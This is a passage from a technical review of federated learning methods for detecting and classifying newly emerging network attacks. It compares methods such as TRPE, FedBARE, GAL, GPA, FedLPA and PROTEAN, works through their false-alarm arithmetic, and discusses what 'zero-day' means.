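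Each client sends one prototype per class, so a class held by fewer than three clients can't form its own cluster. This is a serious limitation when an attack has reached only one or two sites. Lowering the minimum cluster size to one would not work, because almost every prototype would form its own cluster at the smallest radii, and TRPE takes the largest cluster count across all radii.

The limit matters even when ten of 1,000 sites hold the new class. If the server draws 50 sites per round, three or more of those ten take part in the same round only about once every 91 rounds. Keeping prototypes from earlier rounds would shorten the average wait for three holders to about seven rounds.

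The paper shows plots of correctly grouped prototypes from a sample of tasks, but gives no error rate for the counts. Some errors seem likely in its main test, which has 20 new classes per task. Each client receives 40% of those classes, and ten clients take part in each round. If only those ten send prototypes, then on average about three of the 20 classes will have fewer than three prototypes.

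### When the count is wrong

The researchers do not test the effect of a wrong count. An extra row should do little harm, since no client has examples for it. If a row is missing, either one class has no output or two classes have to share one. The proxy server passes on only the number of classes, and the paper does not explain how a client learns which row belongs to which of its classes. In the experiments, the dataset's numbering probably determines the match.

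False alarms could do more damage. Only clients that have raised an alarm train the new rows, and the server averages the rows over only those clients, so the others can't dilute or suppress the new class. But a client that raised a false alarm would send prototypes of ordinary traffic and old attacks, and the proxy server would count these as new classes. Even a client that does have the new class would cause this error, because it would also send prototypes of the ordinary traffic in its current data. TRPE's tests avoid the problem because their tasks never overlap. In practice, the proxy server could discard prototypes that lie close to those of known classes before it counts the rest.

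TRPE's entropy test works without labels, but its clients still need a label for every training example to compute prototypes and train the model. A client that had recorded the attack as ordinary traffic might therefore raise a correct alarm and then train the model on the wrong label.

The ablation study doesn't cover the detector or the counter, and the researchers gave both to all the competing methods too. The accuracy results therefore measure only how well TRPE learns after it has noticed a task. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, final accuracy was:

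| Version | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Basic prompts | 68.4 |
| With a loss that separates the classes' features | 82.8 |
| Also starting from the prompt of a related old task | 86.4 |
| Full TRPE | 87.6 |

The best competitor, HiDe-Prompt, also reached 82.8%. When clients moved to new tasks at different times, TRPE still reached 86.2%.

### When the model is sure and wrong

A detector based on uncertainty fails if the model makes confident predictions about inputs from classes it has not learned. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) write in *Known Meets Unknown* that this happens when an unknown class resembles a known one, so that their features overlap. A new variant of an old attack would be a typical case. To address this, they make small changes to the model's parameters and use the resulting variation in its predictions as a further sign of uncertainty.

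*FedBARE* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in a federation whose server had 40 labelled pictures of each of six animals. The 100 clients had unlabelled pictures of these animals and of four kinds of vehicle. The vehicles were there from the start, so they were unknown to the model but not emerging classes. Clients trained on the model's predictions wherever its confidence was at least 95%.

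In one run, 89% of the vehicle pictures received a confident animal label, often "cat", while only 61% of the animal pictures received a confident and correct label. With six classes, a picture labelled with 95% confidence has an entropy of at most 0.28. Even if the model were completely unsure about the other 11% of vehicle pictures, the average entropy across all vehicle pictures would be at most 0.45. A client whose data switched entirely from animals to vehicles therefore could not trigger TRPE's rule.

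This model had already trained on vehicles labeled as animals, so the example is more extreme than a class that has just arrived. It is closer to an attack that several sites have been recording as ordinary traffic for weeks.

FedBARE corrects the model at the server after each round, using only the server's labelled pictures. One correction deals with a general preference for some class. If the "cat" output gives every picture 2 points too many, the odds of "cat" against any other class are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times too high, for trucks as well as for cats. The server can detect this without seeing a truck. For each output $k$, it computes $b_k$, the average score on labelled pictures of the other animals, and adds a penalty for differences between these averages:

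$$L = \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (b_k - \bar b)^2}{V + \epsilon}$$

Here $K$ is the number of known classes, $\bar b$ is the mean of the $b_k$, $V$ is the variance of all the scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The other correction improves a set of yes-or-no detectors, one for each known class. The "dog" detector has only the other five animals as negative examples, so it may accept a truck whose features lie in a different direction from all five. FedBARE therefore generates artificial negative examples in every direction around the average dog, at a distance of $D + \sqrt{d}$, where $D$ is the distance to the nearest other class and $d$ is the number of features. Distances are scaled by how much features normally vary. FedBARE also generates artificial positive examples closer to the real dogs, which keep the detector from rejecting dogs too.

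The table shows the effect of each correction. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random unknown picture as more suspicious than a random known one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Version | Vehicles with a confident label, as % of all client pictures | Confident labels that are correct (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither correction | 36.7 | 48.1 | 75.8 |
| Balanced outputs only | 18.0 | 58.6 | 81.9 |
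| Artificial examples only | 17.7 | 62.7 | 82.7 |
| Both | 8.5 | 72.6 | 84.0 |

The AUROC figures are averages over three runs with a more uneven split of the data, while the other columns come from single runs. Each correction roughly halves the number of vehicles that get a confident animal label, and together they cut it by more than three quarters. Vehicles make up about 40% of the clients' pictures, so about one vehicle in five is still mislabeled this way.

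Over 12 settings, FedBARE's AUROC was on average 22 points higher than that of FedOpenMatch, an earlier method for the same problem, but FedOpenMatch did no better than guessing in some of those settings. FedBARE's average lead over FedSSB, the strongest competitor at detection, was about three points.

For emerging classes, the most relevant test uses pictures from other datasets, which no client had during training. In the setting used for the AUROC column, the full method scored 80.3% on these pictures and 87.8% on the vehicles. If the scores of known and unknown pictures follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 80%, a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of known pictures catches only about a third of unknown ones.

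FedBARE needs no labels at the clients, but it only rejects unknown inputs. Sorting them into new categories without labels is a separate problem.

### Nine correct alarms out of 59

A client can combine many inputs before it raises an alarm, so its alarms can be more reliable than a verdict on a single picture. Even so, most of them may be false. *With invented figures*, suppose a detector flags 90% of the holders and 5% of the other clients. Among 1,000 sites with ten holders, it raises nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones. The chance that a given alarm is correct is

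$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

Catching every holder would raise this only to 17%. Reducing the false alarms helps far more:

| Other sites wrongly flagged | False alarms | Correct alarms, ten holders | Correct alarms, one holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 15% | 2% |
| 1% | 10 | 48% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 90% | 47% |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded for this reason that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the problem persists and that researchers still have no clear idea how low the rate must be.

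If the 59 flagged sites trained a new output row together, as in TRPE, the nine holders would have only 15% of the weight between them, assuming equal amounts of data. Dilution would return, and so would suppression if the other 50 sites trained the row on ordinary traffic.

### Waiting for a second site

The server could wait until several sites report the same new class, for example by sending similar prototypes. Counting alarms alone would not work well, because the number of false alarms typically varies by about seven from one check to the next, and the sites that have the new class add only nine.

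Suppose each of the 50 false alarms is equally likely to involve any of 100 kinds of odd but harmless traffic. Also suppose that a real attack reaches one new site every five days, and that the detector has a 90% chance of catching it at each site immediately but otherwise never catches it there.

| Matching alarms required | Harmless kinds that pass | Average days until the attack passes |
|---|---|---|
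| 1 | 39 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 17 |

Requiring three matching alarms, as TRPE's clustering does in effect, removes nearly all false alarms but delays detection by about 11 days. An attack that stays at one site never meets this requirement.

Agreement among clients also helps less when false alarms have a common cause. For example, a software update could make traffic look odd in the same way at hundreds of sites on the same day. In *Gains*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to tell such changes from new classes. They found that changed inputs mainly affect the features a model extracts, whereas new classes mainly affect its classifier's parameters.

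Statisticians have studied the same trade-off in networks of sensors. In *One shot schemes for decentralized quickest change detection* (2008), each sensor adds up evidence over time and reports only when the total passes a threshold. The centre acts on the first report. The paper proves that this is close to the best possible way to detect the first change when the sensors are independent and false alarms have to be very rare.

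If a change matters only once it has reached at least $\eta$ of $N$ sensors, the centre can use a rule from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), which adds up the $N-\eta+1$ smallest totals and compares the sum with a threshold. With 1,000 sites and $\eta = 3$, this leaves out the two highest totals, so two affected sites can't raise the alarm by themselves. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (2016) waits for several alarms because some sensors may be corrupt.

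For an attack at a single site, gathering more evidence there is the better choice. Each site can repeat the check on fresh traffic and report only if it fails every time. If one of 1,000 sites has the attack, the share of alarms that are correct rises from 2% after one check to 24% after two and 85% after three, while the chance of detecting that site falls from 90% after one check to 73% after three. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a site with unusual equipment may fail every check, and an analyst would have to examine its traffic to find out why.

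## Finding new categories in unlabelled data

A detector can set unfamiliar inputs aside, but it doesn't sort them into classes. If ten sites each have a few hundred unfamiliar network connections, these could all come from one new attack or from five. Category discovery sorts such inputs without labels by grouping those with similar features and treating each group as a class.

*Federated Continuous Category Discovery and Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Global Prototype Alignment (GPA). The clients first train a shared classifier on labelled examples of the known classes. Later they receive unlabelled data from emerging classes, which no client had before. GPA builds on Global Alignment Learning (GAL), which several of the same researchers introduced two years earlier in *Federated Continual Novel Class Learning*.

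### Grouping at the clients, then at the server

Both methods find the new classes in the same way:

1. Each client compares the features of every unlabelled example with the output rows of the known classes. In GAL, an example counts as new if its cosine similarity to every row is below 0.5.
2. The client groups its new examples with k-means. It doesn't know how many new classes it has, so it makes as many groups as there are known classes, on the assumption that there are fewer new classes than known ones.
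3. It sends the centre of each group to the server. It does this only once.
4. The server pools all the centres and estimates the number of new classes with DBSCAN, in the same way as TRPE.
5. The server groups the pooled centres again, this time with k-means and the estimated number. The results are the global prototypes, one for each new class.

TRPE can count a class only if at least three clients have it, whereas GAL needs only two neighbouring centres, which can come from the same client. With 80 known classes and 20 new ones, each client sends 80 centres, or at least four per new class on average. A class that only one client has can therefore form its own cluster.

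Sending so many centres could cause trouble when there is only one new class. In the example of 1,000 sites with 20 known classes, each holder would send 20 centres for the same attack. If they fell into three tight clumps, the server would count three attacks. The smallest number of new classes in GAL's tests was five:

| True number of new classes | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 19 |
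| Estimate, ImageNet subset | 5 | 8 | 12 | 17 |

The average error over 15 such tests on three datasets was 9.5%, compared with 46% and 100% for two earlier methods. Most errors were undercounts, which force some new classes to share an output row.

### The same class in different places

The server has to group the centres before the clients start training on the new data, because uneven data make the groups harder to match. The GAL paper applied existing discovery methods to such data and observed that the features of one new class moved further apart from client to client, but it gives no measurement of this.

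This probably happens because a client without labels learns whatever separates the groups in its own data. Suppose two sites both have the new attack. The first also has an attack that differs from it in packet size, so training there emphasises packet size. The second also has another attack that differs from it in timing, so training there emphasises timing. The two sites then represent the new attack differently, and the server may treat it as two classes. GAL and GPA counter this by training all clients towards the same global prototypes.

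### Scoring groups that have no names

The new outputs of such a model have numbers but no names, so ordinary accuracy is undefined. Researchers instead pair groups with true classes in whichever way gives the highest accuracy:

$$\text{ACC} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_i = \pi(\hat y_i)\,\big]$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the group that the model assigns to example $i$, $y_i$ is its true class, and $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing of groups with classes. With 20 groups there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ pairings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

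*As an illustration*, suppose the test data contain 50 connections from each of attacks A and B, and ten from a rarer attack C.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 5 | 40 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 45 | 5 | 4 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The best pairing matches group 1 with B, group 2 with A and group 3 with C. It gets 91 of 110 connections right, or 83%. If the model had put all ten C connections into group 2, the score would still be 77%, even though the model would not have separated attack C from attack A.

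A model that has learned nothing about the new classes still scores above zero. On the 20 new classes of CIFAR-100, the shared model scored 13.4% before it trained on any of them. Calculating the score requires the true labels, so a live federation can't do it.

### Learning from the model's own labels

Clients have to train on pseudo-labels, which are labels that the model assigns itself. Many are wrong at first, and training on them can entrench the mistakes. GAL therefore lets each example count towards several classes. If $z$ is the example's feature vector, $p_c$ is the global prototype of new class $c$, and $d$ is the distance between two vectors, the loss is

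$$L = \sum_c q_c\, d(z, p_c), \qquad q_c = \frac{e^{\,z\cdot p_c/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,z\cdot p_j/\tau}}$$

with $\tau = 0.07$. Suppose an example belongs to class B, but the model gives A a weight of 0.6 and B only 0.4. An ordinary pseudo-label would pull the example entirely towards A. If we treat the weights as fixed, this loss pulls it towards A with strength 0.6 and towards B with strength 0.4, so the mistake does less damage. But the small $\tau$ limits this tolerance to close calls. If the similarity to A is higher by 0.3, A's weight is already about 73 times B's.

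The initial values of the new output rows matter more than the loss. GAL sets them to the global prototypes. The table gives accuracy on the new classes in percent.

| Version | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 45.8 | 32.7 | 29.7 |
| With an earlier loss based on pairs of examples | 44.7 | 32.1 | 25.0 |
| With new output rows that start at random | 21.0 | 19.2 | 20.0 |

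On CIFAR-100, an older method called AutoNovel rose from 33.4% to 43.7% when its output rows also started from the global prototypes. Most of GAL's advantage on that dataset therefore comes from the grouping at the server. But the same change made AutoNovel worse on the ImageNet subset.

GPA adds a contrastive loss that uses the same kind of weights, and it also trains on blends of examples. Its published algorithm starts the new rows at random, so the added losses presumably do what the starting values did in GAL.

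### A backbone that hardly moves

To protect the known classes, GAL freezes their output rows and blends the backbone after local training with the one from before the new classes arrived:

$$\theta \leftarrow 0.99\,\theta_{\text{before}} + 0.01\,\theta_{\text{trained}}$$

GPA blends its backbone in a similar way. Accuracy on the known classes of CIFAR-100 was 72.7% beforehand, 72.6% after GAL and 71.9% after GPA, so the model forgot very little.

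Letting GPA's backbone change more, by giving the old and the trained backbone equal weights, lowered accuracy to 64.0% on the known classes and from 52.3% to 38.2% on the new ones. Training on unreliable labels seems to damage the features that the model needs for both. The method therefore has much the same limit as one with a frozen backbone.

### What GPA gained

The tests used CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes of small photographs) and 100 classes from ImageNet, with 20 classes from each held back as new. Further tests used pictures of bird species, car models and plant specimens. GAL's experiments had ten clients, five of which trained in each of 30 rounds. GPA's main tests evidently had the same set-up, since the competing methods have identical scores in both papers.

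Wang and colleagues report that GPA was 5.7 to 13.1 points more accurate on new categories than the best existing methods. On CIFAR-100, it was also 6.5 points ahead of GAL, though accuracy over all 100 classes rose only from 67.3% to 68.0%.

The researchers divided the data with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares. A smaller value of its parameter $\alpha$ makes the shares more uneven. The table again gives accuracy on the new classes.

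| Data | GAL, CIFAR-100 | GPA, CIFAR-100 | GPA, Tiny-ImageNet | GPA, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one place | 47.7 | 56.5 | 45.7 | 43.1 |
| Uneven ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 45.8 | 52.3 | 39.1 | 37.4 |
| Very uneven ($\alpha = 0.001$) | 36.2 | 44.7 | 34.0 | 32.6 |

Even with all the data in one place, GPA put more than 40% of the new images in the wrong group. Spreading the data very unevenly across clients lowered its accuracy by another 10 to 12 points. The number of clients mattered much less: GPA still reached 51.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 100 clients.

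GPA's lead depends partly on the starting network. In the supplement to *Federated Continuous Category Discovery and Learning*, the researchers repeated the comparison with a large pretrained network, and the lead over the next best method shrank to between 2.1 and 5.4 points. An operator can pretrain a network on public data without using the clients' data, as in several of the methods with frozen backbones. Wang and colleagues nevertheless consider such pretraining unrealistic in federated learning because the clients' data are private.

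### When known and new classes are mixed

*Federated Generalized Category Discovery* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies clients whose unlabelled data contain both known and unknown classes. In the paper's example, research stations around the world photograph birds and label only some of the pictures, and the rest may show known or unknown species. In the experiments, every class is in the clients' data from the start, so the "new" classes are unlabelled but do not emerge over time.

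In the AGCL method, each client groups its features and describes every group by a mean and a variance. The server draws an artificial feature vector from each group, adds the group's mean, and clusters the results from all clients. The clients then train with both their own groups and the server's.

The server's groups improved accuracy only a little. With five clients, they raised overall accuracy from 52.2% to 53.1% on bird species and from 79.5% to 81.4% on cat and dog breeds. With ten clients, they changed it by at most 0.3 points on three other datasets. AGCL also needs labelled examples at the server to estimate the number of classes at test time.

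Kim, Lee and Han (2025), in *FedLPA*, drop that requirement, along with the assumption that groups are about equally large. Each client works out the groups as follows:

1. It links examples with similar features. It also assigns pseudo-labels to unlabelled examples that the model confidently recognises as a known class.
2. It strengthens links between examples with the same label or pseudo-label, and removes links between those with different ones. It also removes weak links.
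3. It runs Infomap, an algorithm that looks for sets of examples that a random walk along the links would seldom leave. Each set becomes a group, so nobody has to specify the number of groups.

During training, FedLPA's loss penalises any difference between the model's average prediction for a batch and the actual shares of the groups in that batch. If a batch has 90 examples from one group, eight from another and two from a third, a method that assumes balance would push the average prediction towards a third for each group, and so move examples from the large group into the small ones. FedLPA pushes it towards 90%, 8% and 2%. This should suit a new attack in mostly ordinary traffic, provided that the attack forms its own group.

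The table compares accuracy on new categories with five clients and very uneven data ($\alpha = 0.05$). Kim and colleagues took AGCL's figures from the original paper.

| Dataset | AGCL | FedLPA |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 54.2 | 60.1 |
| Car models | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 80.7 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.0 | 50.9 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 67.0 | 65.9 |

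FedLPA is well ahead on three datasets but slightly behind on the last two. The harm from assuming balance is clearer in the results of another competitor, SimGCD, which encourages the model to use all classes equally. Although Kim and colleagues gave it the true number of new classes, it reached only 30.4% on the new categories of CIFAR-100.

FedLPA still needs a cut-off for weak links, which affects how many groups it finds. Kim and colleagues set the cut-off at a similarity of 0.6 for the bird, car and pet datasets, and at 0.4 for the others. An operator facing an unknown kind of attack would have to guess the cut-off.

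The finished FedLPA classifier has outputs only for the known classes, which is a bigger obstacle for network defence. The server finds new classes by clustering a collection of unlabelled test images, so a site that received a single suspicious connection could not use the model to assign it to a new class. GPA, by contrast, adds an output row for each new class.

The scores for AGCL and FedLPA are also not comparable with those in the GPA tests. AGCL and FedLPA are scored by the best single pairing of predicted groups with classes, known and new together, while GPA must give known classes their correct names. In the GPA supplement, which tests GPA and AGCL with the same pretrained network, GPA reached 55.6% on the new classes of CIFAR-100 and AGCL reached 50.2%, even though AGCL also received labelled examples of known classes.

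### A category at one client

Neither GAL nor GPA reports how many clients held each new class. A common method divides each class's images among the clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with concentration $\alpha$. With 500 images of a class and ten clients, about five clients would get at least one image at $\alpha = 0.1$, and nearly always just one client would at $\alpha = 0.001$.

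If the researchers split the data this way, the bottom row of GPA's results is close to a test in which only one client holds each new class. Its accuracy of 44.7% on CIFAR-100 is then a good result, because the model started at 13.4%. But each of these clients would have all 500 images of its class and take part in half the rounds. All the new classes would also be equally scarce, as in the test of projected rehearsal.

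The first site with a new attack may have only a handful of examples, while hundreds of other sites have odd but harmless traffic that passes the filter for new examples. GAL's loss would make this worse because its weights cover only the new classes and add up to 1. If the attack is the only new class, every example that passes the filter gets a weight of 1 for that class. The other sites would then train the model to classify their harmless traffic as the attack.

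A client with few samples also has less privacy. *Federated Continual Novel Class Learning* argues that group centres do not correspond to real data, and an attempt to rebuild images from three centres produced nothing recognisable. But a site that has 15 strange connections and must make 20 groups sends the server each connection's individual feature vector, much as in STSA-E.

*When the Cross-Silo Federation Goes Offline* (Eslaminia, Nahrstedt and Shao, 2026) tests the case where only one client has the new classes. Three sites train a classifier for six conditions of a metal-welding process and then disconnect. A fourth site joins with 108 unlabelled records, 24 from each of three new conditions and six from each old one. For every known condition, the site has a small network that reconstructs the features of typical records. If all six networks reconstruct a record badly, the site treats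 the record as new. It then groups the new records with DBSCAN, adds an output row to the classifier for each group, and trains the model without the other sites. To limit forgetting, it also trains on prototypes that the other sites left behind, or on a few of its own records that the model recognises.

Without any labels for the new data, the model stayed at least 86.8% accurate on the old conditions, a loss of at most 6.3 points. Across the experiments, these two ways of limiting forgetting kept accuracy on the new conditions within 2.6 points of that on the old ones. The test set has only 54 records, so small differences mean little. The holder also had an easier task than a site under attack, since two thirds of its records came from new conditions and no other client diluted its training.

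A class that only one client holds may later appear on a second client. In GAL and GPA, clients send their centres once per learning stage, so a site that meets the attack afterwards has to wait for the next stage. *Generalized Category Discovery in Federated Graph Learning* (2026) describes a server that keeps a lasting list of prototypes. The server adds groups that match nothing on the list, and keeps old prototypes even when no current group matches them. A second site could then find the first site's class months later.

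### Who names the group

None of these methods names the new categories it finds. GPA may create an output for "new class 3", but a site needs to know what class 3 is before it can decide whether to block the traffic. The server can't identify the class, because it has only the prototype. It could send the prototype to the clients, and the client with the closest examples could show them to an analyst. The server could then send the name the analyst chooses to every site, along with the output row.

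The analyst would also have to check the grouping. Nearly half of the new images on CIFAR-100 were in the wrong group, so many groups must contain several classes, and some classes must be spread over several groups. The examples closest to a prototype are probably the most typical, but checking only a handful of them may not reveal that a group also contains a second attack.

When a class has very few holders, it may be better to ask the analyst for labels before training. Eslaminia and colleagues also tested their method with labels, and six labelled records for each of the three new conditions, 18 in total, were enough to balance accuracy on old and new conditions. Automatic grouping would still help, because the analyst could review similar records together instead of one by one.

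## New attacks on connected devices over time

New kinds of network attack keep appearing, so defenders have to update a detector repeatedly without losing its ability to recognise earlier ones. Ur Rehman, Bahsi and Kalakoti (2026) simulated such a sequence in *Incremental Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks*. The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of connected devices such as sensors, cameras and, in this study, medical equipment. New kinds of attack arrive during training, but every client receives each one at the same time.

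### Five families of attack

The data come from CICIoMT2024, a public dataset with traffic from 25 real and 15 simulated medical devices. It contains 17 usable kinds of attack in five families, which the researchers introduced one family per period:

1. MQTT attacks, which misuse a messaging protocol common among small devices
2. DoS attacks, which flood a target from one source
3. DDoS attacks, which flood it from many sources
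4. Reconnaissance, such as scanning for open ports
5. Spoofing, in which the attacker poses as another device

In each period, five clients train a shared model for 15 rounds with FedAvg. The researchers then test it on traffic from the next period, which usually includes an attack family it wasn't trained on. They divide the examples of each attack evenly among the clients, so all five have examples of it from its first period, up to about 2,000 each.

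One version of the test has only the labels "attack" and "benign". The other has six labels, one for benign traffic and one for each attack family. In the six-label version, the clients first train on one attack from every family, so the model has learned all six labels before the sequence begins. Later attacks only widen what a label covers. By Webb and colleagues' definition, this is a change within a class, not a new one.

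### A thousand old examples

Ur Rehman and colleagues compared several strategies for updating the model. None of these strategies uses distillation, which Dong and colleagues relied on in GLFC. The table shows accuracy after the last update, when every strategy except the first has trained on all five families.

| Training data in each period | Two labels (%) | Six labels (%) | Training time, two labels (s) |
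|---|---|---|---|
| None after the start | 63.8 | 37.1 | 95 |
| Benign traffic and the new family | 45.9 | 9.1 | 280 |
| The same, plus 100 examples of each old attack | 96.8 | 59.1 | 256 |
| The same, plus 1,000 examples of each old attack | 97.3 | 68.6 | 340 |
| The new family and one attack from every other family | 97.5 | 54.0 | 481 |
| Fresh data for all attacks so far | 98.6 | 71.4 | 689 |

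Training only on the newest family ends up worse than never updating. With six labels, the final score of 9.1% is about what a model would get if it recognised only benign traffic and spoofing, the two labels in its last training data. The drop can be sudden. With two labels, this strategy still scored 96.6% after training on reconnaissance, then fell to 45.9% after training on spoofing. Starting each period from an average of earlier models barely helped.

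Replaying 1,000 stored examples of each old attack prevents most of this forgetting. With two labels, replay comes within 1.3 points of training on fresh data for everything and takes half the time. *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (Banerjee, Bergqvist and colleagues, 2026) also found that replay did best overall. Synaptic Intelligence, which discourages changes to parameters that mattered for earlier data, had almost no forgetting in the same tests and trained efficiently.

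The time saving is less certain with six labels, because the printed totals don't match the times for the individual periods. The totals are 604 seconds for fresh data and 318 seconds for 1,000 stored examples, but the individual times add up to 504 and 468 seconds. If the individual times are right, storing examples reduces the time by only 7%.

Training on one attack from every other family had the highest average accuracy with two labels, 95.7% compared with 93.3% for fresh data. But this strategy includes attacks from families that have not appeared yet, which a real defender could not have. It therefore scored 84.8% when DoS attacks first appeared, while the other strategies scored 68% to 69%. Without that period, fresh data would have a slightly higher average.

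Ur Rehman and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so their results don't show how well each strategy learned the new attacks. When the model with fresh data first trained on spoofing, its overall accuracy rose from 97.8% to 98.6%. A strategy that failed to learn spoofing might have scored almost as high.

A detector may recognise a new family of attacks without any training on it, if the family resembles an old one. On DDoS attacks, a model trained on DoS attacks was 99.6% accurate, while one trained on MQTT attacks was only 31.7% accurate. The 990 sites without the new attack might therefore be able to detect it as an attack before the model can identify which attack it is.

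### Recognising an attack that only other sites have had

In *PROTEAN*, Chennoufi, Han and colleagues (2025) tested a method that shares prototypes as well as model parameters. The test included clients with no examples of some attacks, but every class was present somewhere in the federation from the start, so none was emerging.

1. Each client $i$ trains the model and computes a prototype $C_{i,j}$ for every class $j$ in its data.
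2. The server averages the clients' models and, separately, their prototypes. It sends back the shared model $w$ and the global prototypes $\bar C_j$.
3. In the next round, each client minimises
$$L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_j \lVert C_{i,j} - \bar C_j \rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w_i - w\rVert^2$$
The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second pulls the client's prototypes towards the global ones, and the third keeps its model $w_i$ close to the shared model, as in FedProx.
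4. To classify traffic, a client finds the global prototype nearest to its features.

Hendryx and colleagues also classified by the nearest prototype, but they froze the backbone. In PROTEAN the backbone keeps training, so the clients' features could drift apart and make their prototypes incompatible. The second and third terms limit this drift. A client with no examples of an attack can't suppress that attack by lowering its output row, because the final decision doesn't use the output rows. The client can still change the backbone in ways that make the attack harder to separate.

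The published formula for the global prototype divides by the total number of clients, including those without the class. If only one of ten clients had examples of an attack and its prototype was at (10, 0), the global prototype would be at (1, 0), far from any real example. The working system presumably averages only over clients that have the class.

The tests used ten clients and two datasets. X-IIoTID contains traffic from industrial devices, and 5G-NIDD comes from a 5G test network in Finland. The table gives macro accuracy in percent, with every class counted equally. A smaller $\alpha$ again means a more uneven split.

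| Method | X-IIoTID, $\alpha=0.75$ | X-IIoTID, $\alpha=0.25$ | 5G-NIDD, $\alpha=0.75$ | 5G-NIDD, $\alpha=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 52.2 | 53.6 | 66.1 | 47.4 |
| Shared prototypes, separate models | 64.6 | 57.3 | 56.1 | 44.9 |
| FedProx | 89.7 | 87.3 | 82.3 | 71.7 |
| PROTEAN | 92.7 | 93.4 | 85.8 | 80.0 |

PROTEAN beats FedAvg by 40 points on the more uneven split of X-IIoTID, but FedProx alone beats it by 34. Prototypes probably account for much of the remaining six points, though they did poorly without a shared model.

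In the X-IIoTID test, one client had no examples of four attack types. A model trained only on that client's data scored 0% on all four.

| Attack type | Local training (%) | PROTEAN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ransom denial of service | 0 | 99.6 |
| Reconnaissance | 0 | 77.2 |
| Tampering | 0 | 100.0 |
| Weaponization | 0 | 100.0 |

A client in the 5G-NIDD test had only benign traffic. With PROTEAN, it reached between 76% and 99.9% on the seven attack types for which the paper gives results.

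These clients got an accurate detector for attacks they have never had, which is what the 990 sites need. But the zeros are a weak baseline, since no classifier can learn to name a class that is missing from its training data. FedProx would be a fairer comparison, but Chennoufi and colleagues don't report its scores for these clients.

The attacks were also fairly widespread across clients. In the most uneven X-IIoTID split, as described, eight of the ten clients lacked between one and five of the nine classes. At most 40 of the 90 client-class pairs were therefore missing, so each class was present at an average of at least 5.6 clients, but some of those clients may have had very few examples. On the two rarest attacks at each client, PROTEAN averaged 91.3% across both datasets, compared with 58.1% for FedAvg.

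If an attack arrived later, PROTEAN could respond quickly. The first site to see it would send a prototype after its next round of training, and every site could then compare traffic with that prototype. The server would have to keep the prototype when that site missed a round, and the stored copy would slowly go out of date as the backbone changed. Nobody has tested how well this works with a backbone that has not been trained on the attack.

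### What "zero-day" means

PROTEAN needs at least one site to have labelled the attack. Other researchers try to catch attacks that no site has labelled, which they often call "zero-day" attacks. In security, though, a zero-day attack exploits a previously unknown vulnerability, as Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) point out in *Zero Day Attacks*, using the definition of the US standards agency NIST. The name refers to the zero days that defenders have had to fix the vulnerability.

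An attack that exploits an unknown flaw can still behave like earlier attacks. The Log4Shell attacks of 2021 used a flaw unknown to defenders in a widely used logging program, but their goal of running code on other people's servers was an old one. Jibunoh and colleagues reviewed 937 records from 20 years and concluded that the novelty lies in the vulnerability, not in the attacker's behaviour. Their choice of data partly explains this finding, because the two large databases they used list only vulnerabilities exploited before a fix existed. They looked for the source of the novelty in a smaller set of 42 incidents.

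A zero-day attack in NIST's sense may therefore not need a new class. A classifier might correctly assign it an existing label, or detect nothing unusual in its traffic.

Machine-learning researchers usually use "new attack" to mean one that is missing from the training data, and they create one by withholding a known attack. Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) described such a test in *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*. They trained detectors on all but one of nine kinds of attack, then measured the share of attacks of the missing kind that the detectors flagged as malicious. The study did not involve federated learning.

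In one set of tests, a neural network caught at least 84% of the withheld attack in eight cases. The exception was fuzzing, in which an attacker bombards a program with malformed input to find flaws. The network caught only 20% of the fuzzing, though its overall accuracy was 96.9%. When the researchers described the same traffic with a different set of features, it caught 76% of the fuzzing. They found that detection was worst for attacks whose features differed most from the rest, which fits the results for MQTT and DDoS attacks.

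### 108 unseen attacks among 178,000 records

Pasdar, Kasra Kermanshahi and colleagues (2026) designed a detector for military networks with unreliable connections. In *Collaborative Zone-Adaptive Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for IoBT*, they use "zero-day" to mean unobserved attack families, not vulnerabilities. They withheld three families from the initial training: DoS, DDoS and man-in-the-middle attacks (in which the attacker secretly relays messages between two parties).

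Each client is a zone, such as a command post. It combines three signals:

- A shared classifier estimates how likely the traffic is to be an attack.
- A copy of that classifier with trainable adapters does the same for local conditions.
- An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal traffic, reports how badly it reproduces the new traffic.

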